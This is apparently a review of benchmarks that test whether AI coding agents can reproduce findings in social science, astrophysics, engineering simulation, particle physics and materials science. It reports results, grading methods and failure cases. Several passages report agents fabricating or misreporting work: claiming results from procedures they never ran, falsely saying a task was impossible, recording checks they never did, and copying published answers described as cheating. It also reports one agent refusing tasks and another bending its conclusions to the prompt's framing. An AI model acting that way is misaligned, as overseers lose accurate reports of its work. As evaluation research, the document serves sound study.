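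The results also varied between runs. Kohler and colleagues reran their reproductions of 20 papers twice more with Claude Code and with GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. More than 80% of tables stayed within one grade, but about half of the coefficients changed by more than 1.96 original standard errors between runs. Average grades are therefore much more reliable than any single reproduced number.

### Whether the agent or the paper was at fault

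To find the causes of errors in tables with poor grades, Kohler and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare each agent's code with the original. It found between 374 and 494 differences per agent. The largest share arose because the papers' authors had left out or misdescribed something their code did. The agents' own mistakes were the next most common cause, and many of the remaining differences came from missing data or errors in extracting the methods from the paper.

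Three examples show how small the missing details can be:

- In one dataset, the code for Democrats was 200. The paper did not mention this, and Claude Code assumed that it was 100.
- In another, the answers A4 and A5 meant support for the Democrats. Claude Code assumed A1 and A2.
- A third paper reported an F-statistic, a measure of how strongly one set of variables predicts another, without naming the version. The authors had used the one from a particular Stata command. Claude Code used the one built into a Python library.

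GPT-5.4 in OpenCode handled all three better. So a good agent can often recover even when the paper is at fault, and the number of errors attributed to papers differs from agent to agent. Background knowledge helps an agent guess, but only when the authors followed the usual conventions. Claude Code's guess of 100 was reasonable, since 100 is the code for Democrats in standard datasets on the US Congress.

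The division of errors between papers and agents is also less exact than the counts suggest. One paper used a specialized procedure to estimate an indirect effect, and both Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in OpenCode replaced it with something simpler. The automated audit attributed Claude Code's substitution to the agent but OpenCode's to the paper, although both agents had worked from the same description. The claim that papers cause more errors than agents is plausible, but it depends on many borderline labels like these.

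A smaller experiment also supports this. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce 72 coefficients from a single paper on whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and varied how much information the agents got. Because the agents all worked on the same paper, differences in difficulty between papers can't explain the results.

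Both agents matched every odds ratio and test statistic when they had the original code. When they had only the description of the methods, Claude Code got the sign and statistical significance right for 68.6% of coefficients and Codex for 77.8%, but they matched the exact numbers about 1% of the time or less. The agents could do the statistics, but they didn't know several of the authors' choices that were recorded only in the code. For example, the 1996 survey recorded a missing household income as 999,996. The paper doesn't explain how the authors handled this value, and an agent that took it literally would treat respondents with missing incomes as very rich.

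Differences in this choice and three similar ones changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people. One remaining mismatch was a misprint in the paper, which gave a coefficient two significance stars when its test statistic warranted only one.

This is one paper, so the percentages won't carry over to others. But the results with and without the code differ greatly, so an exact-match score on reimplementation measures how fully the authors documented their work as well as how capable the agent is. The same must be true of ML papers, so a comparison between fields would have to allow for differences in how completely each field's authors document their work.

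### Testing a claim on new data

Nguyen and colleagues took the 39 claims in ReplicatorBench from SCORE, a large programme in which human teams replicated claims from the social and behavioural sciences. The agent works through the same stages as the human teams:

1. It reads the paper, extracts the details of the claim and searches the web for data that could test it.
2. It preregisters the replication, which means writing down the data, the method and the test before seeing any results.
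3. It runs the analysis.
4. It decides whether the result meets the criteria for a successful replication.

A bad search doesn't harm the later stages, because the agent then receives the data the human team used. In the main test, it also receives analysis code. The final verdicts therefore don't show how often an agent could replicate a claim entirely by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues tested four OpenAI models in their own scaffold, ReplicatorAgent. Only 19 of the studies have data that an agent could search for on the web. GPT-4o graded how the agent ran the analysis and how it interpreted the results, on a scale of 0 to 100.

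| | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found at least one of the data sources (of 19 studies) | 11 | 11 | 11 | 12 |
| Found all of them (of 19 studies) | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Running the analysis | 80 | 69 | 95 | 95 |
| Interpreting the results | 82 | 87 | 95 | 91 |
| Same verdict as the human team (of 39 claims) | 24 | 19 | 26 | 30 |

GPT-5's 30 correct verdicts are clearly better than the 20 that an agent would get by always answering that the claim replicates. With so few claims, the other models' results are too close to 20 to tell whether they are better than that. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do considerably better. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026) reports that ReplicatorBench has joined the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, where developers can test newer agents on it.

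### Why finding the data is the weak stage

Most studies needed more than one source. A team testing a claim about local economies, for example, might need population figures from one agency, incomes from another and election results from a third. The human teams listed an average of more than four web addresses per study, so an agent could find a useful dataset and still miss most of what it needed.

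The search also takes some scientific judgement, because the agent has to work out which dataset measures the same things as the original study in a different group of people or a different period. Searching for words from the paper's title may turn up the original data or articles about it, neither of which helps. Nguyen and colleagues found that models adapted for web search did no better than general models with a search tool. They suggest that general models are better at reasoning from a claim to a source and refining their queries, while search models return pages that look relevant but aren't the original source.

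Agents also get little feedback when they search for data. A script with a missing package crashes with an error that shows what to fix, but an unsuitable dataset produces no error until someone tries to run the analysis on it, and perhaps not even then. This could explain why the same models are good at debugging and bad at finding data, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test it.

The grading somewhat understates how well agents do at this stage. An agent gets credit only for the sources that the human team used, so a different dataset that would have tested the claim equally well counts as a miss. But the agent doesn't have to give the exact web address. If the human team used a particular page of county population figures on the US Census Bureau's site, the site's address is enough.

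The search scores also can't be compared directly with the scores for the other stages, because those depend heavily on the grader. When GPT-5 was the grader instead of GPT-4o, o3's score for planning the replication fell from 84 to 54, and GPT-4o's score for interpretation fell from 82 to 53. Finding every source for only two or three of 19 studies is a poor result, but it is hard to say how much worse it is than the results for planning or interpretation.

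A successful run did not always lead to the right conclusion. In one study, the agent translated an R script into Python and forgot to load the data, so the script crashed. It fixed the crash by loading "data_clean", but the original script used "data_clean_5pct". Both files existed, so the new script ran without errors and gave the wrong answer. GPT-5 also agreed less often with the human teams' verdicts when it had to write the analysis itself from the new data, even though its plans improved.

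### How this work differs from replicating ML papers

Social science replications depend on details that ML papers seldom involve, such as how variables are coded (party affiliation or missing incomes, for example) and how survey responses are weighted. Survey weights make some respondents count for more than others so that the sample resembles the population. If a survey reached too few young people, each young respondent gets a larger weight. An agent that leaves the weights out will still get a plausible estimate, but of a slightly different quantity.

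Stata and R add to this difficulty because their commands make statistical choices by default. Reimplementing a Stata analysis in Python requires knowing what the original command computed, including choices the paper doesn't mention. An agent's familiarity with these languages may also affect its scores, but some of the difficulty would remain for an agent that knew them perfectly.

Mistakes of this kind can be hard to notice. If an agent mixes up the codes for two political parties, the regression still runs and gives a believable coefficient, possibly with the wrong sign. Mixing up the labels in ML training data usually makes the model's accuracy collapse, which strongly suggests an error. ML code has silent errors too, but it more often comes with a performance figure that can expose them.

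Agents in REPRO-Bench and ReplicatorBench also have to judge whether a claim holds, which is different from getting the numbers right. Alizadeh and colleagues showed this difference in the immigration study, where each agent tested the hypothesis in 20 separate runs. Under a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 10% of runs. When the prompt told it to look for supporting results, this rose to 90%, but its estimates hardly changed, so a benchmark that compared only the estimates would have missed the problem.

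The social science tasks leave out much of what makes ML experiments hard to manage, since none of these benchmarks centres on long training runs or a limited budget of GPU time. *REPRO-Bench* includes only papers that take less than two hours to reproduce, and runs in Kohler and colleagues' tests averaged between 8 and 35 minutes, including the time the agent spent writing code. An agent can usually fix a mistake and rerun the whole analysis.

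An ML agent may have enough compute for only one full training run. It then has to decide which experiment matters most, how far it can shrink the model or the data without changing the result, and when to stop a run that is going badly. It may also need several runs to tell a real difference from random variation, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues removed results that varied between runs. An agent could do very well on all four social science benchmarks and still be bad at deciding how to use limited GPU time.

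## Rebuilding astrophysics results from the paper and its data

Astrophysics is closer to ML in its tools than most social science is. Agents can do the work in Python, and some analyses use a GPU. If unfamiliar languages such as Stata were the main obstacle outside ML, agents should do fairly well here. In the first tests, in 2025, the best model averaged only 22% on ReplicationBench, in which Ye and colleagues give an agent an astrophysics paper and its data but not its code. Newer agents have succeeded at most of the tasks at least once.

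### How ReplicationBench works

The benchmark splits 20 papers into 111 tasks, on subjects from clouds on Mars to satellite trails in Hubble images. Ye and colleagues looked for papers with several numerical results, obtainable data and an author willing to help. The main results also had to be computable in under six hours on an ordinary four-core computer with one GPU. A few results needed much more computing, so the authors supplied intermediate data and those tasks start from it.

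Most of the tasks were written by an author of the paper being replicated. In the social science benchmarks, many errors came from details that the papers left out. An author can more easily notice such gaps and fill them in the instructions, so a failure here is more likely to be the agent's fault. But Ye and colleagues report no attempts by people, so nobody knows how many of the results an outside astronomer could match from the same materials.

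The agent gets the data, the paper's text without its figures, and instructions for each task. Ye and colleagues hid the answers by having a language model copy out each paper in paragraph-sized pieces and replace any number that would give away a result. They then had a model search the masked text for leaks. The process cost less than $5 per paper.

The agent's answers are numbers, which count as correct if they fall within the tolerance that the author set. If a task asks for several numbers, all of them must be right. One task asks for three peaks in the distribution of black hole masses, each with a median and two limits, so a single bad value out of nine means no credit. (It belongs to an extension of 11 more papers, for which a language model drafted the tasks and experts checked them.)

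The overall score is an average over papers, not tasks. One paper on galaxies has ten tasks and the paper on Martian clouds has two, so each cloud task affects the score five times as much as each galaxy task.

Each attempt can last up to six hours and use up to 5 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The agent is prompted to compute everything itself, not to download the authors' code, and to return "None" instead of guessing when it can't obtain a result.

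### Counting stars and rebuilding a force solver

One of the easiest tasks uses the second data release from Gaia, a European space telescope that maps the positions and motions of stars. The agent has to count the stars that meet these conditions:

- The parallax, which is the star's apparent shift as the Earth goes round the Sun, is positive and more than five times its measurement error.
- The table includes a radial velocity, the star's speed towards or away from us.
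- The star is within 250 parsecs of the Sun, measured along the plane of the Galaxy. (A parsec is about 3.26 light years.)

A star's distance in parsecs is roughly 1,000 divided by its parallax in thousandths of an arcsecond, so a parallax of 2 means 500 parsecs. Multiplying that distance by the cosine of the star's angle above the plane gives its distance along the plane. A star 500 parsecs away at an angle of 70° is only 171 parsecs away along the plane, so it counts. An agent that used the straight-line distance would leave this star out, and its total would be too low. The correct total is 864,268, and Ye and colleagues estimate that an expert would need a few minutes.

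At the other end of the scale is a task they expect to take an expert several weeks. Abacus is a program that simulates how gravity gathers matter into large structures. The agent has to rebuild the part that calculates the forces and measure how accurate it is:

1. Divide the simulated volume into 11 × 11 × 11 cells.
2. For each particle, add up the pull of every particle in its own cell and the 124 nearest cells, one by one.
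3. Approximate the pull of everything further away with a faster method, which treats the contents of distant cells as groups.
4. Calculate the same forces again with Ewald summation, a slower and very precise method.
5. Find each particle's fractional error, |F(Abacus) − F(Ewald)| / |F(Ewald)|, and report the median.

Even step 2 needs care. A simulated particle stands for a large amount of matter, so its pull must not become enormous when another particle comes very close. Beyond a distance ε, the force is the usual 1/r². Below it, the force is

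[10 − 15(r/ε) + 6(r/ε)²] × r/ε³,

which falls to zero as the particles meet. At r = ε the bracket equals 1 and the two formulas agree. Here ε is about 5% of the average spacing between particles.

The expected median error is 0.000011, or about one part in 100,000. The agent must therefore write two different force calculations that agree almost perfectly, and a small mistake in either will spoil the result. The instructions describe the method in detail, so the task requires less interpretation than the social science papers do, and most of the difficulty is in the programming and numerical accuracy. The agent could tell that something was wrong if the two calculations disagreed widely, but it has no similar check on the star count.

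### What the 2025 models scored

Ye and colleagues tested seven models in one simple scaffold that let the models run Python and shell commands and edit files. The last column comes from a separate experiment in which the published answers stayed in the text.

| Model | Average score | Best of several runs | Tasks completed | Median run time | Score with answers visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
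| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22% | 39% | 88% | 40 min | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19% | 36% | 89% | 31 min | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19% | 33% | 93% | 37 min | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 18% | 28% | 87% | 18 min | 16% |
| o3 | 16% | 31% | 76% | 5 min | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 33% | 69% | 18 min | 22% |
| o4-mini | 14% | 22% | 61% | 2 min | 23% |

The averages have errors of 2 to 3 points, so the order of the top four models could easily be due to chance. The agents could often do a task but not reliably, and their results varied a lot between runs. Taking the best of several runs (Ye and colleagues report three in one place and six in another) raised most models' scores by 15 points or more.

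Much of the difference between models seems to come from how many tasks they finished. Dividing each model's average score by the share of tasks it completed gives between 20% and 25% for all seven. This calculation is rough, since the models that skipped more tasks may have skipped the harder ones, but it suggests that o4-mini, which typically stopped after two minutes, did worse mainly because it finished fewer tasks.

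All the models did better on tasks that the experts had rated quicker. Giving harder tasks more weight lowers every model's score by 2 or 3 points, to 19% for Sonnet 4.5.

On the extension, the same models scored between 12% and 25%, so the low scores don't depend on one set of 20 papers. The ranking changed, with GPT-5 first and Sonnet 4.5 fourth, but each model was run only once on the extension, and Ye and colleagues warn that scores can shift by about 5 points between runs.

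### Newer models and other scaffolds

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) converted more than 80 benchmarks to a common format and ran eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 54 of them. Their version of ReplicationBench has 90 tasks from 17 of the original benchmark's papers. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 48 attempts per task.

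On 79 of the 90 tasks, scores differed among the 16 combinations of model and scaffold, so at least one attempt earned credit on each of those tasks. Very few of the 90 are therefore entirely out of reach. The count of 79 can't be compared with the 39% that Sonnet 4.5 reached by itself, because it pools many agents and treats a task solved once in 48 attempts the same as one that nearly all of them solved.

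Some of the successes may also overstate the agents' ability. Shi and colleagues warn that an agent with unrestricted internet access can sometimes download a benchmark's published answers, although they don't name ReplicationBench as an example.

Faulty tasks could push scores the other way. When Shi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, they rejected roughly a third as broken. They normally confirm that a reference solution passes each task, but they report no pass rate for ReplicationBench, and five of its tasks consistently timed out. Errors in CORE-Bench became apparent only once agents were good enough to reach them, and the same could happen with ReplicationBench.

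The 2025 scores also need caution because they come from a single scaffold, and changing the scaffold had large effects on CORE-Bench. Shi and colleagues found a much smaller effect on average across their 54 benchmarks, where the gap between the best and worst models was about five times that between the best and worst scaffolds. But their models ranged from the tiny GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which makes the model effect look large. They also averaged each scaffold's effect over all models, so a scaffold that helps one model and hurts another can appear to make little difference. The scaffold's effect could still be considerable on any one benchmark.

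The 22% is therefore best read as a result for 2025 models in a basic scaffold. It is poor evidence of how hard astrophysics is for current agents, but the records of those attempts still help show what went wrong.

### Where the attempts went wrong

Ye and colleagues had the papers' authors and other experts read the agents' logs, and they sorted the failures into three categories: lack of persistence, conceptual or procedural errors, and technical failures.

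Agents often stopped early, wrongly claiming that they lacked computing power or that the task was impossible. This was most common with o3 and o4-mini, whose median runs took five and two minutes, respectively, out of a possible six hours. Some agents submitted fallback answers, or claimed to have obtained results through procedures they never carried out, such as "visual inspection".

Whether an agent gives up early seems to depend more on the model and the scaffold than on the subject. Starace and colleagues saw agents give up early on ML papers too. Shi and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 sometimes gave up on hard questions in general-knowledge and biology tests, and did so more often in a generic scaffold than in Codex.

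The clearest conceptual error came from a paper about gas flowing out of galaxies, based on observations with MUSE, an instrument that records a spectrum at every point in an image. Hot gas emits light at particular wavelengths, which appear as lines in the spectrum. The wider the range of speeds in the gas, the broader the lines. The researchers split each line into a narrow and a broad component to measure the gas that produces the broad one.

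Claude Sonnet 3.7 made this split fairly successfully in the first task. The next task was to estimate how much dust dims the light of each component. It uses the ratio R between the brightness of two hydrogen lines:

reddening = 2.33 × log₁₀(R / 2.85).

Dust blocks blue light more than red, so a higher ratio of red to blue light means more dust. Suppose the ratio were 4.0 for the narrow component and 5.7 for the broad one. Their reddening would be 0.34 and 0.70, so using the narrow component instead of the broad one would roughly halve the estimate.

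The agent was instructed to reuse its earlier split of each line into broad and narrow components, but it wrote new code that fitted only one component to each line. It then recorded that there was no broad component, although it had never looked for one. In a later task, it calculated the mass of the outflowing gas using the brightness, size and speed of the broad component but the dust and density of the narrow one. The code had no obvious fault that would make it crash, but the mass it produced did not correspond to any real body of gas.

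Part of this mistake could happen in any field. An ML agent could just as easily write "no improvement" in its notes for an experiment it never ran, and then build on that note. Noticing the mistake at the end requires some astrophysics, because one has to know that little can be inferred about the dust in front of the outflow from the dust in front of the calm gas. Ye and colleagues point out that experts can identify such errors but others might not.

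In another case, o3 had to compare models of increasing complexity for calibrating a radio receiver. The comparison uses the Bayesian evidence, a measure that rewards a good fit and penalizes needless complexity. The paper gave the equation, but o3 used a different, standard formula. Its results rose steeply and then fell slowly, as they should, but the peak was in the wrong place. The author who reviewed the attempt thought it had captured the "spirit" of the task, which was not trivial.

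Kohler and colleagues saw the same habit in economics, where agents replaced a specialized procedure with a simpler one. Swapping a paper's new training objective for the usual one would do similar damage to an ML replication. An agent that is familiar with ML might even be more likely to do this, since it can only fall back on a standard method that it knows.

The technical failures were more varied:

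- Gemini 2.5 Pro could not process a large set of simulation data within the limits on time and memory. It suspected that one mathematical routine was slow and tried to replace it.
- Claude Sonnet 4 used its tools correctly at first, then made more than ten calls in a row without including any code to run.
- Claude Sonnet 3.7 applied a paper's selection rules to a star catalogue and got zero stars. It suspected a mistake in the units of distance, made several attempts to fix it, and settled for a simpler selection that was wrong.

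ML agents also run out of memory and misuse tools, so only the star catalogue needed much knowledge of astronomy. Some other failures came from old data formats and specialist software, where familiarity with the tools would help. Ye and colleagues don't report how common each kind of failure was, so the examples don't show what share of the low scores came from weak astrophysics.

Ten authors each reviewed three models' attempts at their own papers, rating from 1 to 5 how well the agent understood the task and how well it carried it out. Claude Sonnet 3.7 averaged 4.3 for understanding and 3.4 for execution. Understanding also scored higher for o3 (3.3 and 3.0) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (3.1 and 2.8), but by less. This is consistent with agents having more trouble doing the work than understanding the task, though the two scales have different descriptions. The ratings also probably overstate the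 agents' performance, because authors with several papers reviewed only the one on which agents had scored highest.

### Leaving the answers in the paper

Ye and colleagues also repeated the test without masking the published results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed every task, and its score rose from 19% to 46%. The scores of o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by 7 to 9 points. The other three models scored 2 or 3 points lower, a drop small enough to be chance, since each model had only one run in this test.

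The prompt told the agents that using the paper's own values was cheating. Agents often copied a number only after several failed attempts to calculate it. Agents in Alizadeh and colleagues' social science tests also copied published numbers.

Masking the answers in the papers changes the models' ranking as well as their scores. Sonnet 4.5 did best on the masked papers, but with the answers visible it would have come fifth, and Sonnet 3.7 would have come first by 22 points. A model's scores on an ML benchmark and on one from another field could therefore differ simply because only one benchmark hid its answers, and the size of the difference would depend on how readily the model copies answers it can see.

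Masking can't rule out that agents remember the answers, but when agents had to guess without running any code, they got fewer than 9% right.

### The ML tasks inside the benchmark

Ye and colleagues classify 18 of ReplicationBench's 111 tasks as ML applications. The other 93 comprise 36 in summary statistics and measurements, 20 in Bayesian inference, 16 in model fitting, 16 in data processing, and 5 in simulations or theory.

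One of the papers, AstroM3, is essentially an ML paper. It trains a model on several kinds of data about the same stars, including spectra and changes in brightness. The seven tasks that Ye and colleagues drew from it include classifying stars with and without pretraining, and with only 10% of the spectra. A task from another paper concerns the accuracy of a classifier that finds satellite trails in Hubble images.

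Comparing these tasks with the others would remove several confounds, because the scaffold, time limit, masking and grading style are the same. If agents had a particular advantage in ML, they should do better on the ML tasks than on equally difficult tasks of other kinds. Ye and colleagues don't report scores by type of task, so their results can't show whether agents have this advantage.

Newer data makes the comparison possible. Shi and colleagues have released the records of their runs, labelled by task, and their version includes all seven AstroM3 tasks and the Hubble classifier. Anyone making the comparison would first have to adjust for difficulty, since the experts rated the AstroM3 tasks 5.4 on average, against 4.1 for the whole benchmark. Without that adjustment, agents could appear worse at ML just because the ML tasks are longer.

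Even then, only a large difference would be detectable. If agents solved about 20% of both groups, the gap between 18 ML tasks and 93 others would have a standard error of about 10 points, so a real advantage of less than about 20 points could easily go unnoticed. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because seven of the ML tasks come from one paper, and an agent that misreads that paper's data could fail all seven. Repeating the runs would not help much, because the main limit is the number of ML tasks.

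## Reproducing work that runs in specialist scientific software

Many physicists and engineers work in simulators that specialists spent years building. An agent that uses one rarely has to program the physics. It describes a system, for example by specifying the shape and materials of an antenna, and the software solves the equations. This saves a lot of coding but adds a way to fail, because if the agent describes a system that differs from the one in the paper, the software will still solve the equations for it.

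One task in *PaperBenchX* is to reproduce a set of eight small antennas for a smartphone. The agent works in Ansys HFSS, a commercial electromagnetic solver that divides the space around the antennas into small tetrahedra and calculates the fields in each. HFSS then repeatedly shrinks the tetrahedra and solves again until the answer nearly stops changing. Claude Opus 5 carefully refined its two antenna models through five and seven rounds, using more than half a million tetrahedra in each, and the solutions changed by less than 0.01 in the last round. But the simulated antennas still reflected the wrong amount of signal at the intended frequency. GPT-6-Astra also missed the target, and it had defined one critical length as a parameter without using it in the antenna model.

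The refinement shows that HFSS solved Opus 5's model accurately, but not that the model matched the antenna in the paper. HFSS gives no error message when the two differ.

### How PaperBenchX works

The company UniPat AI released *PaperBenchX* in October 2026. It has 93 tasks from 93 papers, in 12 research areas and 10 software environments. Some of the software is commercial, such as HFSS and the optics package Lumerical. The rest includes Meep (for simulating light), Quantum ESPRESSO (for materials), AutoDock Vina (for fitting drug molecules into proteins) and several robot simulators.

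Eight of the twelve areas concern radio waves or light. They contain 70 of the 93 tasks, so the overall score mostly reflects performance in electromagnetics. The other four areas are computational chemistry with eight tasks, robotics with six, biology with five and materials science with four.

For each task, the agent gets the paper, working software and a description of the result to reproduce, including the conditions to simulate and the evidence to submit. An expert carried out the reproduction in the same environment, then repeated it from a clean copy, and two other experts reviewed the task. This work took about ten hours per task and makes it unlikely that an agent fails because the task is impossible.

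The evaluators rerun every submission from scratch and grade the new output against a hidden rubric, which typically has 38 items. The score for a task is

R = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is the score on item i, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The task counts as a full reproduction only if R is above 0.9. An agent's overall rubric score is its average R over all 93 tasks.

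Each item belongs to one of three stages. Modeling items test whether the agent described the right system. Execution items test whether the software ran properly and left the required records. Validation items test whether the analysis and final numbers support the paper's claim.

Short programs check things like units and tolerances, and GPT-5.6-sol judges the items that need scientific interpretation. It is also one of the ten models tested, which could affect the ranking. UniPat AI tested the grading on deliberately corrupted submissions, but does not report how often the judge agrees with human experts.

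### A grating task, from model to evidence

One of the twelve public tasks comes from a paper on optical gratings. The grating is a stack of six thin layers, in three pairs, with narrow air slots cut through the stack at regular intervals. At most wavelengths, some light reflects and the rest passes through. At certain wavelengths, the slots steer part of the light into the layers, where it travels sideways before leaking out and interfering with the other light. This produces a resonance, a sharp feature in the reflected spectrum.

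The agent has to find these resonances in Meep, which follows light across a grid in small steps of time:

1. Build the stack without slots, and then with slots 0.030, 0.050, 0.070 and 0.150 micrometres wide.
2. Simulate each version along with a matching reference run that measures the incoming light.
3. Calculate the reflected light at each wavelength, and fit a formula to each resonance to get its position and width.
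4. Find the resonances again in a different way, from how quickly light trapped in the grating fades.
5. Repeat the calculation with finer settings to check that the results hold.

The agent has seven hours and eight processor cores, and the simulations must finish within five hours. If the agent can't identify a resonance, it must report that resonance as unresolved and may not fill in the paper's value.

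The rubric's modeling criteria check that the grating has six layers and that the slots go all the way through. The execution criteria check that the rerun produced genuine Meep simulations, with raw data and logs. The validation criteria check that the outgoing power adds up to the incoming power, that the two ways of finding the resonances agree, and that finer settings don't change the answer.

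The modeling check is needed because a wrong grating can pass the other checks. If an agent cut the slots through only two of the three pairs, the power would still add up, the two methods would still agree, and finer settings would still give the same answer, but the resonances would be those of a different grating. To notice the error, the agent would have to compare its geometry with the paper's or ask why its resonances are in the wrong place.

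### Where the agents lose points

The table shows five of the ten agents that UniPat AI tested, including the best and the worst, and the average of all ten. The GPT models ran in Codex and the others in Claude Code.

| Agent | Rubric score | Full-success rate | Modeling | Execution | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 59% | 14% | 73% | 69% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 58% | 13% | 71% | 70% | 51% |
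| GPT-5.6-sol | 55% | 10% | 70% | 71% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53% | 8% | 67% | 67% | 48% |
| HY3 (Tencent) | 28% | 2% | 37% | 41% | 20% |
| Average of all ten | 49% | 9% | 63% | 62% | 43% |

(Fable 5.1 refused 11 of the tasks, and Opus 5's submissions counted in their place.)

The ten agents made 930 attempts, of which 80 scored above 90%. Those 80 attempts covered 22 tasks, and no agent scored above 90% on the other 71.

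Every agent did worst at validation. Validation items also appear to make up roughly two-thirds of the total weight, since the average rubric score of 49% is much closer to the validation average than to the modeling or execution averages. If so, even an agent with perfect modeling and execution would need over 85% on validation to pass the threshold. Of the 304 attempts that scored at least 80% on both modeling and execution, only 53 were full reproductions.

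A modeling mistake can also lower an agent's validation score, because validation items include whether the final numbers match the paper's claim. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is bad at checking its work. One task involved a device for coupling light into a chip that was meant to work equally well for both polarizations. GPT-6-Astra got full marks for execution on this task but 42% for validation, and in one case its coupling for one polarization was only 0.047. Kimi-K3 had the best modeling score on the task, but part of its calculation returned "not a number".

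The task involves 39 variants of the device. UniPat AI suggests checking one case thoroughly before running the rest. Across the ten agents, the average number of turns (rounds of action and response) had almost no relation to the rubric score. On the smartphone antennas, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash took 1,024 turns and scored 15%, while GPT-6-Astra took 187 and scored 44%.

### Right shape, wrong total in particle physics

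Particle physics results make it possible to separate two kinds of error in the final numbers. *Collider-Bench* (Faroughy, Pang and colleagues, 2026) contains ten tasks drawn from four searches for new particles at the Large Hadron Collider. In each, the agent must predict how many collisions of a certain kind a hypothetical particle would have produced.

The agent simulates the collisions with three public programs. MadGraph generates the collisions, Pythia calculates which particles fly towards the detector, and Delphes approximates what the detector would record. The agent then writes code that applies the paper's selection rules, and counts the remaining collisions in each histogram bin. The agent has no access to the physicists' internal software, which the public programs only approximate.

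The error compares the agent's counts ŷₖ with the published counts yₖ:

d = √[ Σ(ŷₖ − yₖ)² / Σyₖ² ].

An attempt passes if d is below 0.33, the largest error on any task when Claude Opus 4.7 used the same programs under a physicist's supervision.

Each predicted count is roughly

ŷₖ = L × σ × β × aₖ,

where L is the size of the dataset, σ measures how often collisions produce the particle, β is the share of its decays that are of the right kind, and aₖ is the fraction of simulated collisions that pass the selection and land in bin k. The first three factors are the same for every bin. A mistake in one of them multiplies the whole histogram by some number c and gives an error of |c − 1|. An agent that used half the correct σ would get a histogram with a perfect shape, an error of 0.5 and a fail.

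Faroughy and colleagues found that agents generally did much better on the shape of a histogram than on its totals. The errors in the totals came from mistakes such as looking up the rate for the wrong process or particle mass, or never applying the rate to the histogram. In one task rated as easy, Claude Opus 4.7 got the shape almost exactly right, with an average error of 0.04 after rescaling, but its error on the actual counts was 11.3, so it predicted about twelve times too many collisions on average.

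Averaged over three runs, GPT-5.5's error was below 0.33 on three of the ten tasks and Opus 4.7's on two. This threshold is hard on the agents because the supervised workflow included comparing the results with the reference values, which the unsupervised agents were not allowed to use. A physicist who can see from the reference value that a total is twelve times too high knows to look for a mistake in the rate.

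When Faroughy and colleagues removed access to the specialist software Delphes, GPT-5.5 wrote a rough detector simulation in Python and did about as well on several tasks as it had with Delphes. It did clearly worse on the tasks from one of the four searches, where the details of the detector seem to matter more.

Time limits caused some errors too. In one run, Opus 4.7 found that the simulated detector was registering a particle that should have been invisible. It corrected the mistake, but the new simulation didn't finish in time, so Opus submitted numbers from the faulty one.

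### A 50-point spread between research areas

In *PaperBenchX*, the ten agents' average rubric score ranges from 34% on radio-frequency filters and related surfaces to 84% on computational materials science. Both fields are outside ML, so "non-ML" can't be treated as a single level of difficulty. If agents scored 60% on a set of ML papers, ML would look much easier than filter design and much harder than materials science.

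Some of the spread may be chance. The filter area has five tasks and materials science has four, so one unusual paper can change an average a lot. The two are also the extremes of twelve areas, and the gap between the extremes of many small groups tends to overstate the real difference. But a 50-point gap is probably too large to be chance alone.

The software is one possible explanation. The public materials task runs in Quantum ESPRESSO, which is free, takes plain text files as input and has many examples online. The public filter task runs in HFSS, whose users need a commercial licence and often build models by hand in a graphical interface. Agents may therefore be more familiar with open packages, especially those they can control from Python.

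Another is how standard the work is. The four materials tasks concern the elasticity of beryllium, the surface energy of aluminium, and the properties of silicon carbide and molybdenum disulfide. These materials are well studied, and researchers apply much the same procedures to hundreds of others. A new filter, however, has its own geometry, and a small error in one dimension can shift the frequencies it lets through. Knowing how to simulate one filter may therefore not help much in simulating the next one exactly.

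Slow simulations could also hurt the agent's performance, because it has fewer chances to find and fix a mistake if each one takes hours. The three public HFSS tasks allow 24 to 72 hours, while the public Meep and Quantum ESPRESSO tasks allow five to seven.

*PaperBenchX* doesn't test any of these explanations, and comparing materials with filters can't separate them, because the more standard work also runs in open software. A comparison within one area would be more informative. For instance, some of the optical chip tasks use Lumerical and others use Meep. If agents did much better in Meep on equally difficult devices, that would suggest that the software affects their performance.

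The benchmark also has no group of core ML papers. The closest group is robotics, where some tasks involve robot controllers trained with ML, but those tasks also depend on robot simulators. So the benchmark alone can't show whether agents find ML papers easier to reproduce than other papers.

### Whether agents are really good at materials science

The 84% comes from only four tasks, so larger materials benchmarks are a useful check. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced AutoMat, a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce 85 claims from ten papers. A language model with access to an expert's solution scores each attempt from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as a success.

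Claude Code with Opus 4.6 did best, with a success rate of 53%, and Codex with GPT-5.4 did worst, with 23%. Success depended heavily on what the agent received:

- With essential code, trained models or data from the original study, success rates were between 37% and 71%.
- With finished simulation outputs that only needed interpreting, they were between 36% and 45%.
- When the agent had to reconstruct the procedure from the paper, sometimes with a template or example, they were close to zero for every agent except Opus 4.6.

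The agents mostly understood what they were supposed to show. Huang and colleagues also had Opus 4.6 read the papers and files without running anything. It scored 4.88 out of 5 for understanding the claims, but for 28 of the 85, it couldn't specify the method and settings well enough even though it understood the claim.

Many of the claims rest on density functional theory (DFT), a way of calculating how electrons behave in a material. Repeating a DFT calculation with the same input file on the same system gives exactly the same answer. But papers seldom include the input file or list every setting, so anyone reproducing the work has to know what a sensible researcher would have chosen.

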